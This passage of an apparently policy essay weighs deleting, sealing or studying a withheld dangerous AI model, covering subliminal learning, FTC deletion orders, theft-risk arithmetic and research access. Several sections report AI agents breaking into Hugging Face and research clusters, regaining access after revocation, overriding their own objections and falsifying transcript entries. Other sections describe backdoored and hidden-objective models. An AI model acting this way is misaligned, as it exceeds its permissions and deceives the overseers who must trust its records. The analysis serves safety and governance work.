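2. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else.
3. They fine-tune a student model on about 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often picks the same animal as its teacher. In one of Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the share of answers naming owls rose from 12 per cent to more than 60 per cent. Students in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) also mentioned owls when answering everyday questions. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites experiments in which students picked up misaligned behaviour as well.

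*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a geometric explanation, which can be illustrated with models that have only two weights. The original model is at (0, 0), and training the teacher to love owls moves it from there to (1, 0). Training on the teacher's numbers moves the student from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0.2). This reduces its squared distance from the teacher from 1 to 0.9² + 0.2², or 0.85. The student gets closer because part of its step is in the same direction as the teacher's, although nobody trained it on owls. A student that started from a different model would probably gain less, since its first weight may have a completely different function.

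Cloud and colleagues accordingly found the effect when teacher and student shared the same starting weights, but not when their starting weights differed. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found a much weaker effect even without shared starting weights. They trained small Pythia models on one another's numbers and compared each student with controls. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97 per cent of the students beat every control, and their preference for the target animal typically rose by about 35 percentage points more than their matched control's. When the models had different starting weights and saw their training data in a different order, 19 per cent beat every control, typically by less than one point.

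Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all of a model's weights instead of a LoRA add-on, and that it often disappeared when they changed the instructions shown to the student. Tang and colleagues found the effect with full fine-tuning, but in a model with only 160 million weights.

Most of these experiments transferred preferences, such as a liking for owls, which are very different from abilities such as breaking into a bank. Cloud and colleagues did transfer a simple ability in a toy case, where a small network learned to recognise more than half of a set of handwritten digits by copying a teacher's irrelevant outputs on random noise. This worked only if both networks had the same starting weights. Nobody appears to have recovered a frontier model's skills this way.

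For a withheld model, the more realistic risk is that its faults return. A developer might delete a deceptive model but keep the base model it was made from. If the developer then trained that base on harmless-looking data the deceptive model had written, some of the deception could come back. An outsider with a different base model would probably gain much less from the same data. The developer can reduce the risk by keeping the old model's writing out of the training data for any model that shares its base.

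It should also delete any stored probabilities for the next token, which contain much more information than the text alone. When Tang and colleagues trained student models on such probabilities, having a teacher from the same model gave no consistent advantage. In one of these experiments, a few hundred distinct texts produced about 90 per cent of the effect of 20,000. However, the teacher was still available to score whatever the student wrote, which would be impossible with a deleted model.

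### Tasks, code and memory

Training tasks and their automatic graders show what the developer taught the model and how, though they contain none of its weights. In the earlier example, a set of 100,000 tasks would cost $100 million to replace. If the grader is itself a model trained on the withheld model's judgements, it also preserves some of what that model learned.

Code and training settings take up so little space that a thief can copy them in seconds, without the large transfer that might reveal a theft of weights. They could also save an outsider more money than the final training run costs, because the outsider could skip experiments that use more computing than that run. The outsider would still need the chips for the final run.

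Staff memories are the least complete of these sources, and the developer cannot delete them. Engineers know which ideas failed, roughly how large the model was and which data helped most. They can take that knowledge to a competitor, although they will forget details over a long pause.

### What the FTC makes companies destroy

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and privacy law, has already defined what a company must delete besides a model. Under a remedy called algorithmic disgorgement, a company that collected data illegally must destroy both the data and the algorithms it built from them. The FTC first used this remedy against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica in 2019, according to Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024).

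Everalbum ran a photo storage app and used its customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The FTC's 2021 *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 30 days to delete the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. It had 90 days to delete the numerical descriptions it had made of faces without consent, along with "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" from customers' biometric information. Everalbum had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The order also bound any company that took over the business.

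The FTC used almost the same definition in 2022 against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its children's app Kurbo, which had collected data without proper parental consent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) points out that the FTC demanded the deletion of models even though the case wasn't really about their use. In 2023 the FTC went further with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose face recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid had to delete the images and any algorithms or other products developed from them, and instruct third parties to do the same.

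A similar clause for a withheld model would also need to cover cloud providers and outside testers. The words "in whole or in part" would make the clause cover more than the model's developer might expect. The lawyers Gesser, Rubin and Gressel note that models often use other models' outputs, so one order may require the destruction of several. If a withheld model had written even a small part of the training data for a commercial product, that product would have to be destroyed too. The FRONTIER Act's default is narrower, covering only later models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs.

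A clause that covered only what people had made from the withheld model would miss its earlier checkpoints, because the model came from them. The order would have to name those checkpoints separately. The FTC's definition in the Everalbum case also left out general code and expertise.

Everalbum later renamed itself Paravision. In its 2022 compliance report, Paravision stated that it had confirmed the deletions to the FTC on time. It also advertised its face recognition as among the highest-ranked in the world, trained on public datasets, data from consenting employees and images bought from third parties. Nobody outside the company can tell how this software compares with the deleted models, but the company clearly stayed in the face recognition business without them.

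The public knows about this only because the FTC agreed to publish the report after a request, which the World Privacy Forum describes in *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*. Less is known about other deletions. In April 2026 the AI company Clarifai said it had deleted three million photos that the dating site OkCupid had supplied in 2014, along with the models trained on them. Clarifai did not answer when Reuters asked how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them (*AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny*, 2026). The evidence of deletion in these cases is mostly the companies' own statements, and proving that nothing is left is a separate problem.

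### The laboratory that kept the last checkpoint but one

Suppose a laboratory called Alder trains a model for 100 days at $5 million a day and saves a checkpoint every evening. The finished model turns out to be very good at hacking. Alder announces that it has deleted the model, but keeps the checkpoint from day 99 in case it wants to continue training.

With the day-99 checkpoint, Alder can finish the model again for $5 million. If there is a 50 per cent chance that it will want the model back, the expected cost of deletion falls from $250 million to $2.5 million. But a thief who steals the checkpoint gets practically the same model and could do about the same $100 billion of harm. If the chance of theft is 0.1 per cent, the expected harm is still about $100 million. Alder is in effect still storing the model, so the checkpoint needs as much protection as the final weights would.

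Alder could instead keep the last checkpoint that passed its tests for dangerous hacking, say from day 70, and delete everything after it. Repeating the remaining 30 days of training would then cost $150 million. If costs fall threefold a year, a criminal group with $5 million, the code and the data could afford this after about 3.1 years, compared with 4.2 years if Alder had deleted every checkpoint. Alder should probably choose an even earlier checkpoint, because the tests may have missed abilities that a little more training would bring out.

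The model's other outputs also remain. Alder has two commercial products trained partly on the model's writing, and they bring in most of the company's revenue. Its safety team has thousands of test transcripts, which are the best evidence of how the model behaved but also contain working attacks. If somebody sues over the model, Alder may be legally required to keep all of this. The order against Everalbum made an exception for evidence in pending litigation, on condition that Everalbum described what it had kept and deleted it within 30 days after the duty to keep it ended.

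A reasonable compromise would be to delete the fine-tuned and distilled versions, the stored probabilities and most of the logs. Alder could keep the commercial products if they pass the same hacking tests as the day-70 checkpoint. It could also keep the test scores, the written findings and a small set of transcripts with the attack code removed, all stored offline. The safety team could no longer check its findings against the full logs, or search them for warning signs that nobody had thought of at the time.

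## How theft risk compares across the options

Taking a model out of daily use probably reduces the risk of theft more than any later choice about how to seal it. Researchers who run a model every day need decrypted weights on networked machines, which many people and AI agents can reach. After deletion, a thief has to find a forgotten copy or rebuild the model. If the developer seals the model instead, a thief usually needs both the encrypted file and its key, or has to steal the weights while someone has them decrypted.

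### What a thief would need

| Option | What a thief needs | Who could help | When the weights are readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily internal use | Control of a machine that runs the model, and a way to send the file out | Researchers, engineers, cloud providers' staff, AI agents | Constantly |
| Deletion | An overlooked copy, or leftovers and enough chips to finish the training | Former staff, cloud providers, outside testers | Until staff destroy the last copy |
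| Offline storage by the developer | The storage media and the key | The custodians, or managers with authority over them | While staff seal the model, and at every opening |
| Split key | The encrypted file and enough shares of the key | Several shareholders, or a government that can coerce them | While staff seal the model, and at every opening |
| Government custody | The file and the key, possibly from a single agency | Officials, contractors, guards | During an unencrypted handover, and whenever the agency runs the model |
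| Timed encryption | The file, and either patience or a way to open the lock early | Operators of the network that publishes the key | From the set date, unless a second key protects the file |

Deleting the weights removes the obvious target for a thief. Leftovers such as logs and training code may be easier to steal than the weights were, because staff often keep them on ordinary work machines. But most of them are of little use to a thief who doesn't have a large number of chips.

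With offline storage, a thief has to steal both the storage media and the key, but the two thefts may not be independent. Suppose thieves have a 2 per cent chance of getting the media during the pause and a 5 per cent chance of getting the key. If the thefts are independent, the chance of getting both is 0.1 per cent. If there is also a 0.2 per cent chance that a manager with authority over both sites helps the thieves, the total rises to 0.3 per cent. Two-thirds of the risk then comes from the manager, and better locks would hardly reduce that part.

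A government that takes custody of models from several companies will probably keep them together. If it puts five models in one vault, the chance of a successful break-in might be 0.1 per cent. With five separate vaults, each equally secure, the chance of losing at least one model would be about 0.5 per cent. Theft from the shared vault is less likely, but the thief would get all five models. A foreign intelligence service would also put more effort into stealing five models than one, so the chance of a break-in to the shared vault might be higher than 0.1 per cent.

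The experts RAND interviewed gave similar estimates for ordinary hacking, but very different ones for physical break-ins, eavesdropping, bribery and attacks through suppliers. To steal a sealed model, a thief would have to rely mostly on the methods the experts disagreed about. Sealing a model therefore lowers the risk of theft but makes that risk harder to estimate. The experts did agree that insiders are a significant danger.

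### Why a model in daily use is easier to steal

RAND's guide to securing AI systems describes deployed models as prime targets because they connect to other infrastructure and outside networks. A model that only employees use has fewer connections, but it may be more dangerous than anything the company sells. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that developers should identify internal models that pose more risk than their best public model and give them stronger protection by default. Researchers still need to work with those models, which limits how far developers can isolate them.

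Theft risk also rises with the number of people who have access. If each person has a 0.01 per cent chance a year of leaking the model, through dishonesty or carelessness, the total risk is about 0.1 per cent a year with ten custodians and about 5 per cent with 500 researchers and engineers.

The large size of a model's weights protects a sealed model better than one in use. A research cluster needs fast connections, but a machine used only to study a withheld model needs to send out little more than text. If its hardware limited output to 100 megabytes a day, a thief would need about 55 years to copy two terabytes of weights through that connection.

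Serving customers also exposes a model to distillation by rivals. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, suggests that developers may be able to stop direct attempts but will find it harder to stop rivals from buying other people's conversations with the model.

### Thefts and leaks up to December 2026

No developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights from the developer's own systems. Both leaks that RAND counts involved copies that developers had given to others. Meta had shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers before someone posted it online in March 2023. In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of the company's models. A developer that withholds a model should therefore first make sure testers and customers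 destroy any copies they have.

Insiders have stolen other AI secrets. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Prosecutors identified 105 of the documents as trade secrets about Google's AI chips and the supercomputers it builds from them (Bloomberg's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*). Ding had told investors that his Chinese start-up could replicate Google's technology. The case concerned equipment for training models, not model weights.

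Ding did not have to break in, and his uploads continued for about eleven months. He was not arrested until March 2024, almost two years after the first upload. A custodian who copied a withheld model could do a great deal of damage in that time.

The case also suggests that harsh maximum penalties may deter insiders less than lawmakers hope. A jury convicted Ding of both economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In August 2026 the judge threw out the espionage convictions, each of which carried up to 15 years in prison, because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Ding received a sentence of one year less a day for the remaining counts (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*,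 2026). In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to the case, including Ding's company.

On 30 September 2026, a hidden recording device was found behind a television in an executive conference room at OpenAI. Prosecutors have charged one of the company's engineers with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. OpenAI has no indication that the engineer improperly accessed or took model weights, according to *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026). The complaint does not explain what the recordings were for. A thief could use a microphone to learn where the storage media are and who has the keys, though not to copy the two-terabyte file itself.

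Outsiders gained use of Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model, but apparently did not obtain its weights. On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly since the day Anthropic announced its limited release. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and guessed where the model was, with help from information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, 2026). Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems and had found no evidence that its own core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

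The group reportedly did not use Mythos for cyberattacks. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access. He also thought China had already gained access, but offered no evidence beyond how easily the forum's members had. The incident is a good argument against relying on a limited release to contain a dangerous model. It is weaker evidence about sealed storage, which has no running service for outsiders to find.

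### When the thief is an AI

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to a wider group that also attacked OpenAI's own research computers. On 19 July some of them gained full administrator access to a research cluster, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI has not reported that they copied any weights, and it is not publicly known whether they could have reached any from there. An agent trying to copy a model could have used the same access to look for one.

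OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs much earlier. One team noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced a security alert to the hacking tests on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop them. In early July, staff took the compromised system offline and revoked the agents' credentials, but by 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet. Agents running on a different model later regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind.

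Unlike most human thieves, an AI thief may already be inside the developer's network, working day and night and sharing what it finds with other copies of itself. It could find an overlooked checkpoint on a research server or a key in a cloud service, or try to persuade or deceive the custodians. A withheld model could itself attempt a theft whenever researchers open it for study, so they should run it on machines with no outside connection.

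### The break-even calculation

The first rule in this comparison, *p* × *H* against *q* × *C*, assumed that deletion removes all risk and that a stored model has no research value. A fuller version drops both assumptions. The developer should keep the model only if

(*p_keep* − *p_delete*) × *H* < *q* × *R* + *V*

*p_keep* is the chance that an outsider gets the model if the developer keeps it, and *p_delete* is the chance if the developer deletes it. *V* is the model's research value, and *R* is the retraining cost, written as *C* earlier. *H* is still the harm from a theft, and *q* is still the chance of wanting the model later. All the numbers below are illustrative.

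If *H* is $100 billion, *R* is $500 million, *q* is one half and *V* is zero, keeping the model is worth $250 million. Dividing that by *H* gives 0.25 per cent, the most extra theft risk the developer should accept. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Highest acceptable extra risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25% |
| *H* is $10 billion | 2.5% |
| *H* is $1 trillion | 0.025% |
| *R* is $50 million | 0.025% |
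| *R* is $2 billion | 1% |
| *q* is 10% | 0.05% |
| *q* is 100% | 0.5% |
| *V* is $1 billion | 1.25% |
| *V* is $10 billion | 10.25% |

The harm from theft probably matters most, because nobody can estimate it to within a factor of ten. The developer should use the average harm across all possible outcomes, weighted by probability, which can be very different from the most likely harm. If a theft has a 90 per cent chance of doing $1 billion of harm and a 10 per cent chance of doing $1 trillion, the average is about $101 billion. A developer that used the $1 billion figure would accept an extra theft risk of 25 per cent, about a hundred times what the average would justify.

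The value of studying the model could also decide the answer, since it has no obvious upper limit. If it is more than $250 million, it exceeds the expected cost of retraining. The chance that the developer will want the model back matters less, because even if that were certain, the acceptable risk would only double.

The retraining cost will fall over time, and the harm from theft may fall too. If other developers are catching up and both fall by two-thirds in a year, the limit stays at 0.25 per cent. In a strict pause, the harm might stay at $100 billion while cheaper chips alone cut the retraining cost to $225 million after two years, which would lower the limit to about 0.11 per cent. A developer that was right to keep the model at first might then have reason to delete it.

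Deleting the model reduces harm from theft only to the extent that it lowers the probability that a thief has the weights. If a thief already has them, that probability is 100 per cent whether the model is kept or deleted, so deleting it prevents none of that harm.

Past thefts can't show whether a developer is within a limit as low as 0.25 per cent. Suppose five leading developers have each held frontier weights for four years without a theft. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, those 20 developer-years are compatible with a risk as high as 14 per cent a year. Lowering that figure to 0.25 per cent would take about 1,200 developer-years without a theft. Some thefts may also have stayed secret. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public.

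The probabilities in the next table are therefore guesses. They cover a three-year pause in which nobody opens a sealed model. The split-key figure assumes that thieves have a 10 per cent chance of getting the encrypted file and a 1 per cent chance of getting enough key shares to decrypt it.

| Option | Chance that an outsider gets the model | Extra risk compared with deletion | Extra expected harm |
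|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.05% | None | None |
| Split key | 0.1% | 0.05% | $50 million |
| Government custody | 0.1% | 0.05% | $50 million, plus any misuse by the government |
| Offline storage by the developer | 0.3% | 0.25% | $250 million |
| Daily internal use | 3% | 2.95% | $2.95 billion |

On these guesses, splitting the key is clearly better than deletion, while the developer's own vault only breaks even. Government custody also just breaks even when possible misuse adds $200 million of expected harm, as in the earlier example. Daily use would be justified only if the model's work were worth at least $2.7 billion. The order of the sealed options could easily change. A vault with half the assumed risk would be comfortably better than deletion, and a split key would be worse than deletion if one government could coerce most holders of the key shares.

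Opening a sealed model adds to these risks. If each opening carries a 0.05 per cent chance of theft, it adds $50 million of expected harm, so the custodians should agree to it only for research worth more than that.

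## What safety researchers need from a sealed model

If each opening of a sealed model adds $50 million of expected harm, researchers should open it only for questions they can't answer any other way. Some people argue that there will be many such questions, because a dangerous model is the best evidence of how dangerous models arise. Retraining might not reproduce the fault that made the developer withhold the model. Others argue that researchers can learn enough from transcripts, training records and weaker models, at much less risk.

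A 2025 Anthropic experiment supports keeping the weights. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded. The fourth could only question the model, and it failed. Four teams is a very small sample. The training data also helped the successful teams, so the result supports keeping good records as well.

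Outside reviews of written evidence have had mixed results. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, has assessed Anthropic's reports on the risk of its models sabotaging people's work. METR (2025) found the evidence in a pilot report "reasonably complete". In its review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR was also more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A withheld model has no such track record, so its investigators would depend more on experiments.

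### What outsiders could examine after the July break-in

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate how its agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, list what they had to work with:

- about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning
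- more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another
- conversations with nine OpenAI researchers
- roughly $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which they used to analyse the rest.

The investigators could not run the locked research prototype, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators also had no direct access to OpenAI's data systems, although they could ask for more records and often got them.

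These extra records changed the findings. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but the investigators came three times, for a total of six days. They began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and soon had about 285. OpenAI later estimated that these covered about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. On the third visit, with a nearly complete set, the investigators found that some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts, in about 7 per cent of transcripts. All the cases they saw were small tests, but they couldn't rule out better-hidden cases.

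A developer that deletes a model and keeps only a small selection of its transcripts may lose information that later turns out to matter. If the model was deceptive, some of the records it keeps may also be false.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Investigators of a sealed model should have an unrelated model read the transcripts if they can.

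The records still showed how the agents had organised themselves, why they had joined the attack, and that they had hardly ever considered alerting a human. OpenAI made two further findings that did not require the prototype's weights. Because it also had the training records, it found that agents had probed its systems more and more often during a training run that contributed to the prototype, and that the training had rewarded this. It also ran its current monitoring system on the old transcripts and found that the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

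But OpenAI concluded only that the rewarded probing "may have contributed" to the later behaviour. To test this, researchers could take a checkpoint from before the probing became common and train two copies of it, one with rewards for probing and one without. If only the rewarded copy later attacked outside systems, the evidence that the rewards contributed would be much stronger. For this experiment, the early checkpoint is more useful than the final weights.

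The investigators' agreement with OpenAI left out three subjects that METR had earlier proposed for such inquiries: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training and how to correct it. More transcripts might have answered the first question, but somebody would probably have to run or retrain the model to answer the other two properly. The inquiry was therefore limited by its agreed scope as well as by the locked weights. OpenAI also redacted some details of how it had trained and used the prototype.

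Anthropic agreed to broader terms for METR's inquiry into incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during security tests. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. Anthropic could discover one of the incidents only because it had kept the transcripts. That incident took place in January, and Anthropic did not discover it until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

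### Which questions need the weights

Researchers need the weights to see what happens inside a model. As a model reads or writes each token, it calculates many intermediate numbers, called activations. A transcript records the text but not these numbers. If the weights still exist, researchers can feed an old transcript back into the model and record the activations for each token. The model only reads the transcript during this process, so it cannot act.

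In July, for example, some agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and then did it anyway. Researchers could look for a pattern in the model's activations that appears just before an agent overrides its own objection. If they found one, they could check whether other models have a similar pattern and use it as an alarm. Once the weights are gone, nobody can recover those activations. Another model could read the same transcript, but its activations would show only how that model processes the text.

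Researchers also need the weights to test a fix. OpenAI now trains its models to stop safely when a task is impossible, because agents given impossible tasks accounted for much of the July activity. If the same training stopped the prototype from misbehaving, that would be good evidence that it works. Success with a new model is weaker evidence, because that model might never have misbehaved even without the training.

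Researchers may also want to know whether a fault survives further training. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. The researchers planted this fault deliberately, and one that arises by accident may be easier or harder to remove. A sealed model with an accidental fault would let researchers test this.

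Other experiments require a working model but not direct access to its weights. Researchers could give the model the July tasks again with one change, such as a clear way to report that a task is impossible, and count how often it still tries to break out. They could do this through an interface while the custodians kept the weights.

### Ways of giving researchers access

The more closely researchers can examine a model, the more they can learn and the easier it becomes to steal or misuse.

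| Arrangement | What researchers can do | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Questions through a guarded interface | Test behaviour in new situations | The model's answers, which could include working attacks or help someone train a copy |
| Supervised visits to an isolated room | Almost anything, including further training | Decrypted weights, to anyone who can defeat the room's controls |
| Approved code in a trusted execution environment | Run tests and measurements that they wrote in advance | The approved results, and the weights if the chip has a flaw |
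| Exported measurements | Analyse activations elsewhere, for as long as they like | Data that could help a thief rebuild parts of the model |
| A weaker stand-in model | Anything the stand-in's owner allows | Nothing from the sealed model |

An interface is the easiest of these to set up, but its filters can block the research. When Wijk and colleagues began using GPT-5.6 Sol, its safeguards against hacking interfered with their analysis of the attack. OpenAI switched the safeguards off for them, a step they called crucial. Researchers who study a model withheld for its hacking ability would probably need the same exemption. Because the model would then run without those safeguards, the interface should be inside a secure building, and the model should have no tools that reach outside.

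Government institutes have had similar access to commercial models. In 2025 Anthropic let the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test versions of Anthropic's models with fewer safeguards than the public ones. The British institute has since reported an incident during its tests of Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic plans to assess those transcripts too. An outside tester needs containment at least as good as the developer's, even if its staff are trustworthy.

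OpenMined, a non-profit that builds tools for studying private data, ran the most relevant trial of the approved-code approach with Anthropic and the British institute. A trusted execution environment let the institute test a model without seeing the weights or showing its test questions to the model's owner. The partners used GPT-2 instead of a frontier model, so they did not test the procedure at frontier scale. This arrangement suits a fixed list of tests. It is less useful for exploring, because researchers often choose the next experiment after seeing the last result, and each new program would need approval.

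Exporting all the measurements researchers take inside a model would be impractical because there is too much data. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each of which produces 16,000 numbers, called activations, per token. At two bytes per number, that is 3.2 megabytes per token. A transcript of a million tokens would produce 3.2 terabytes, more than the two terabytes of weights. If the room's hardware allowed only 100 megabytes out each day, researchers could export the full activations for about 31 tokens a day. They would have to do most of the analysis inside and take out summaries, such as one score per token, which would take up two megabytes for a million tokens.

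GPT-5.6 Sol would be a natural stand-in for the July prototype. It is similar in size, it is already on sale, and it powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. Researchers could study its part in the incident without opening a sealed model. A model with a planted fault is a weaker substitute. METR (2026) gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misconduct when it assessed how the leading companies' agents behave. Stand-ins are most useful for rehearsing an experiment, so that researchers can find mistakes before they run it on the sealed model.

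The isolated room is the only arrangement in the table that allows repairs and further training on the sealed model itself, at least with current tools. It should be the last resort, because the weights are decrypted for the whole visit.

### Who should approve experiments

The developer's research managers should not decide alone who may study the model, since they might want it for other work or fear what a study would reveal. A small panel could include a custodian, a security specialist and safety researchers from outside the company, and the security specialist should have a veto. Applicants would have to explain why they cannot answer their question using records and stand-in models, and list everything they want to take out of the room where they study the sealed model.

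The panel should also group experiments. Five separate openings would add about $250 million of expected harm, while one opening for all five would add $50 million, plus the risk from keeping the model open longer.

It should also settle the terms of publication in advance. In the July inquiry, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues stated that, apart from the cases they flagged, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that, in some editorial judgements, they had considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. A panel that controlled access would reduce this pressure, because investigators would no longer depend on the developer's goodwill.

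### How to keep research from becoming ordinary use

A developer will be tempted to use a sealed model. OpenAI trained the July prototype to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, skills that are valuable in a commercial product. Astra went from restricted internal work to general sale within weeks, as had always been planned. A developer that means to withhold a model for years has to prevent the same progression.

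The simplest rule is to let researchers study the model but not use it to do research. They could measure its activations or test a repair, but they could not ask it to write software, produce training data or design its successor. They also could not ask it to do alignment research, because the company could then run thousands of copies as research staff and describe all their work as safety work.

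A limit on output would make the rule easier to enforce. With 10 million tokens a day, researchers could collect 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each, which is plenty for most tests of behaviour but far too little to replace a research department. OpenAI eventually let the METR team use up to 400 million tokens a minute of GPT-5.6 Sol, a rate that would use up the daily allowance in 1.5 seconds. Someone outside the company should compare the machine's logs with the list of approved experiments. The custodians should also keep the model's answers out of all training data.

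### Studying the model and then deleting it

A reader suggested to Häggström that a dangerous model could be studied offline and deleted on a fixed date. This would provide much of the research value without years of storage. The date should depend on how soon the research stops being worth the risk.

Suppose 20 researchers work in the isolated room, and each has a 0.01 per cent chance a year of leaking the model, as in the earlier example. If a theft would cost $100 billion, the expected harm is about $17 million a month, on top of a one-off $50 million for the opening. Suppose also that the first month's findings are worth $200 million and that the value halves every month after that. The team should stop after four months, because the fourth month's findings are worth $25 million, which is more than the monthly expected harm, but the fifth month's would be worth only $12.5 million. The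 four months' findings would be worth $375 million in total, at an expected cost of about $117 million.

Nobody can predict the value of research this precisely, and the July inquiry suggests that people underestimate how long they need. If Wijk and colleagues had stopped after the two planned days, they would have missed the falsified entries. A sensible rule might let the panel grant one extension, and only for a named experiment. The team should start with work that nobody could repeat after deletion, such as recording activations, and leave open-ended exploration until last. It should also list every modified copy it creates, because a repaired version of the model would still have most of the original's dangerous abilities.

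The main argument against deleting the model after the study is that researchers may later have better tools. On the earlier guesses, keeping it under a split key for another two years would add about $33 million of expected harm, and opening it again would add $50 million. The panel should keep the model if it expects a second study to be worth more than about $83 million. A second study is more likely to be worth that much in a worldwide pause, when nobody is allowed to train a newer model with the same fault. If other companies are still training frontier models, researchers will probably soon have more recent examples to study.

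## Whether deletion can be proved and can serve as a commitment

A developer that deletes its model can no longer study it, but its rivals have less reason to keep racing if they can see that the developer cannot resume quickly.

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why giving up an option can help the person who gives it up. One of his examples is a kidnapper who wants to free his hostage but fears that she will go to the police. She would promise to stay silent, but he knows that she would have no reason to keep the promise once she was free. Schelling suggests that she give up her freedom to testify, and perhaps save her life, by confessing to a crime of her own or committing one in front of the kidnapper, who could then expose her if she talked.

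A developer that has paused but kept its model is in a similar position to the hostage. Its rivals know it could break its promise within days. Deleting the model would make the promise more believable, if the rivals could verify the deletion.

In a 1997 article on foreign policy, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways of making such signals believable. Leaders tie their hands when they ensure that going back on their word would hurt them, for example by making a public promise that voters would punish them for breaking. They sink costs when they spend resources they can't recover whatever happens, for example by mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war.

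A developer that deletes a model loses something that would cost perhaps $500 million to replace, and it would need months of training before it could resume. The delay probably matters more, because a leading company can easily afford the retraining. But a developer that keeps a secret copy loses no money and can resume at once.

### Two developers deciding whether to pause

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that Anthropic said in June 2026 that it would support a pause only if several leading developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions. Even if they all agreed, each would still have to worry that another might suddenly start again.

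Suppose the only two developers are Ash and Elm. If either refuses to pause, both keep racing and each scores 0. If both pause, both announce that they have deleted their best models. A developer that secretly keeps a copy can resume at once and take a decisive lead. The table gives illustrative scores, with Ash's score first.

| | Elm deletes its model | Elm keeps a secret copy |
|---|---|---|
| Ash deletes its model | 10, 10 | −90, 30 |
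| Ash keeps a secret copy | 30, −90 | 0, 0 |

If Ash is honest and thinks the chance that Elm has kept a copy is *b*, it can expect to score 10 × (1 − *b*) − 90 × *b*, or 10 − 100*b*. Pausing is therefore better than racing only if *b* is below 10 per cent.

If Ash could verify that Elm had deleted its last copy, Elm would gain by deleting it, because both would then pause and Elm would score 10 instead of 0. If Ash can't check, Elm does better by keeping a copy, whatever Ash does. Ash can work this out, so it has no reason to believe Elm's announcement. Both keep racing, although both would have preferred an honest pause.

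Imperfect checks can change this. Suppose Ash is honest, there is a chance *d* of catching Elm before it can use a secret copy, and sanctions would then leave Elm with a score of −50. Cheating gives Elm an expected score of 30 − 80*d*, which is less than the 10 it gets for honesty if *d* is above 25 per cent. But if a decisive lead were worth 300 to Elm instead of 30, *d* would have to be above 83 per cent. A government that expects the model to decide a war might need even closer watching.

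### Why nobody can prove that no copy exists

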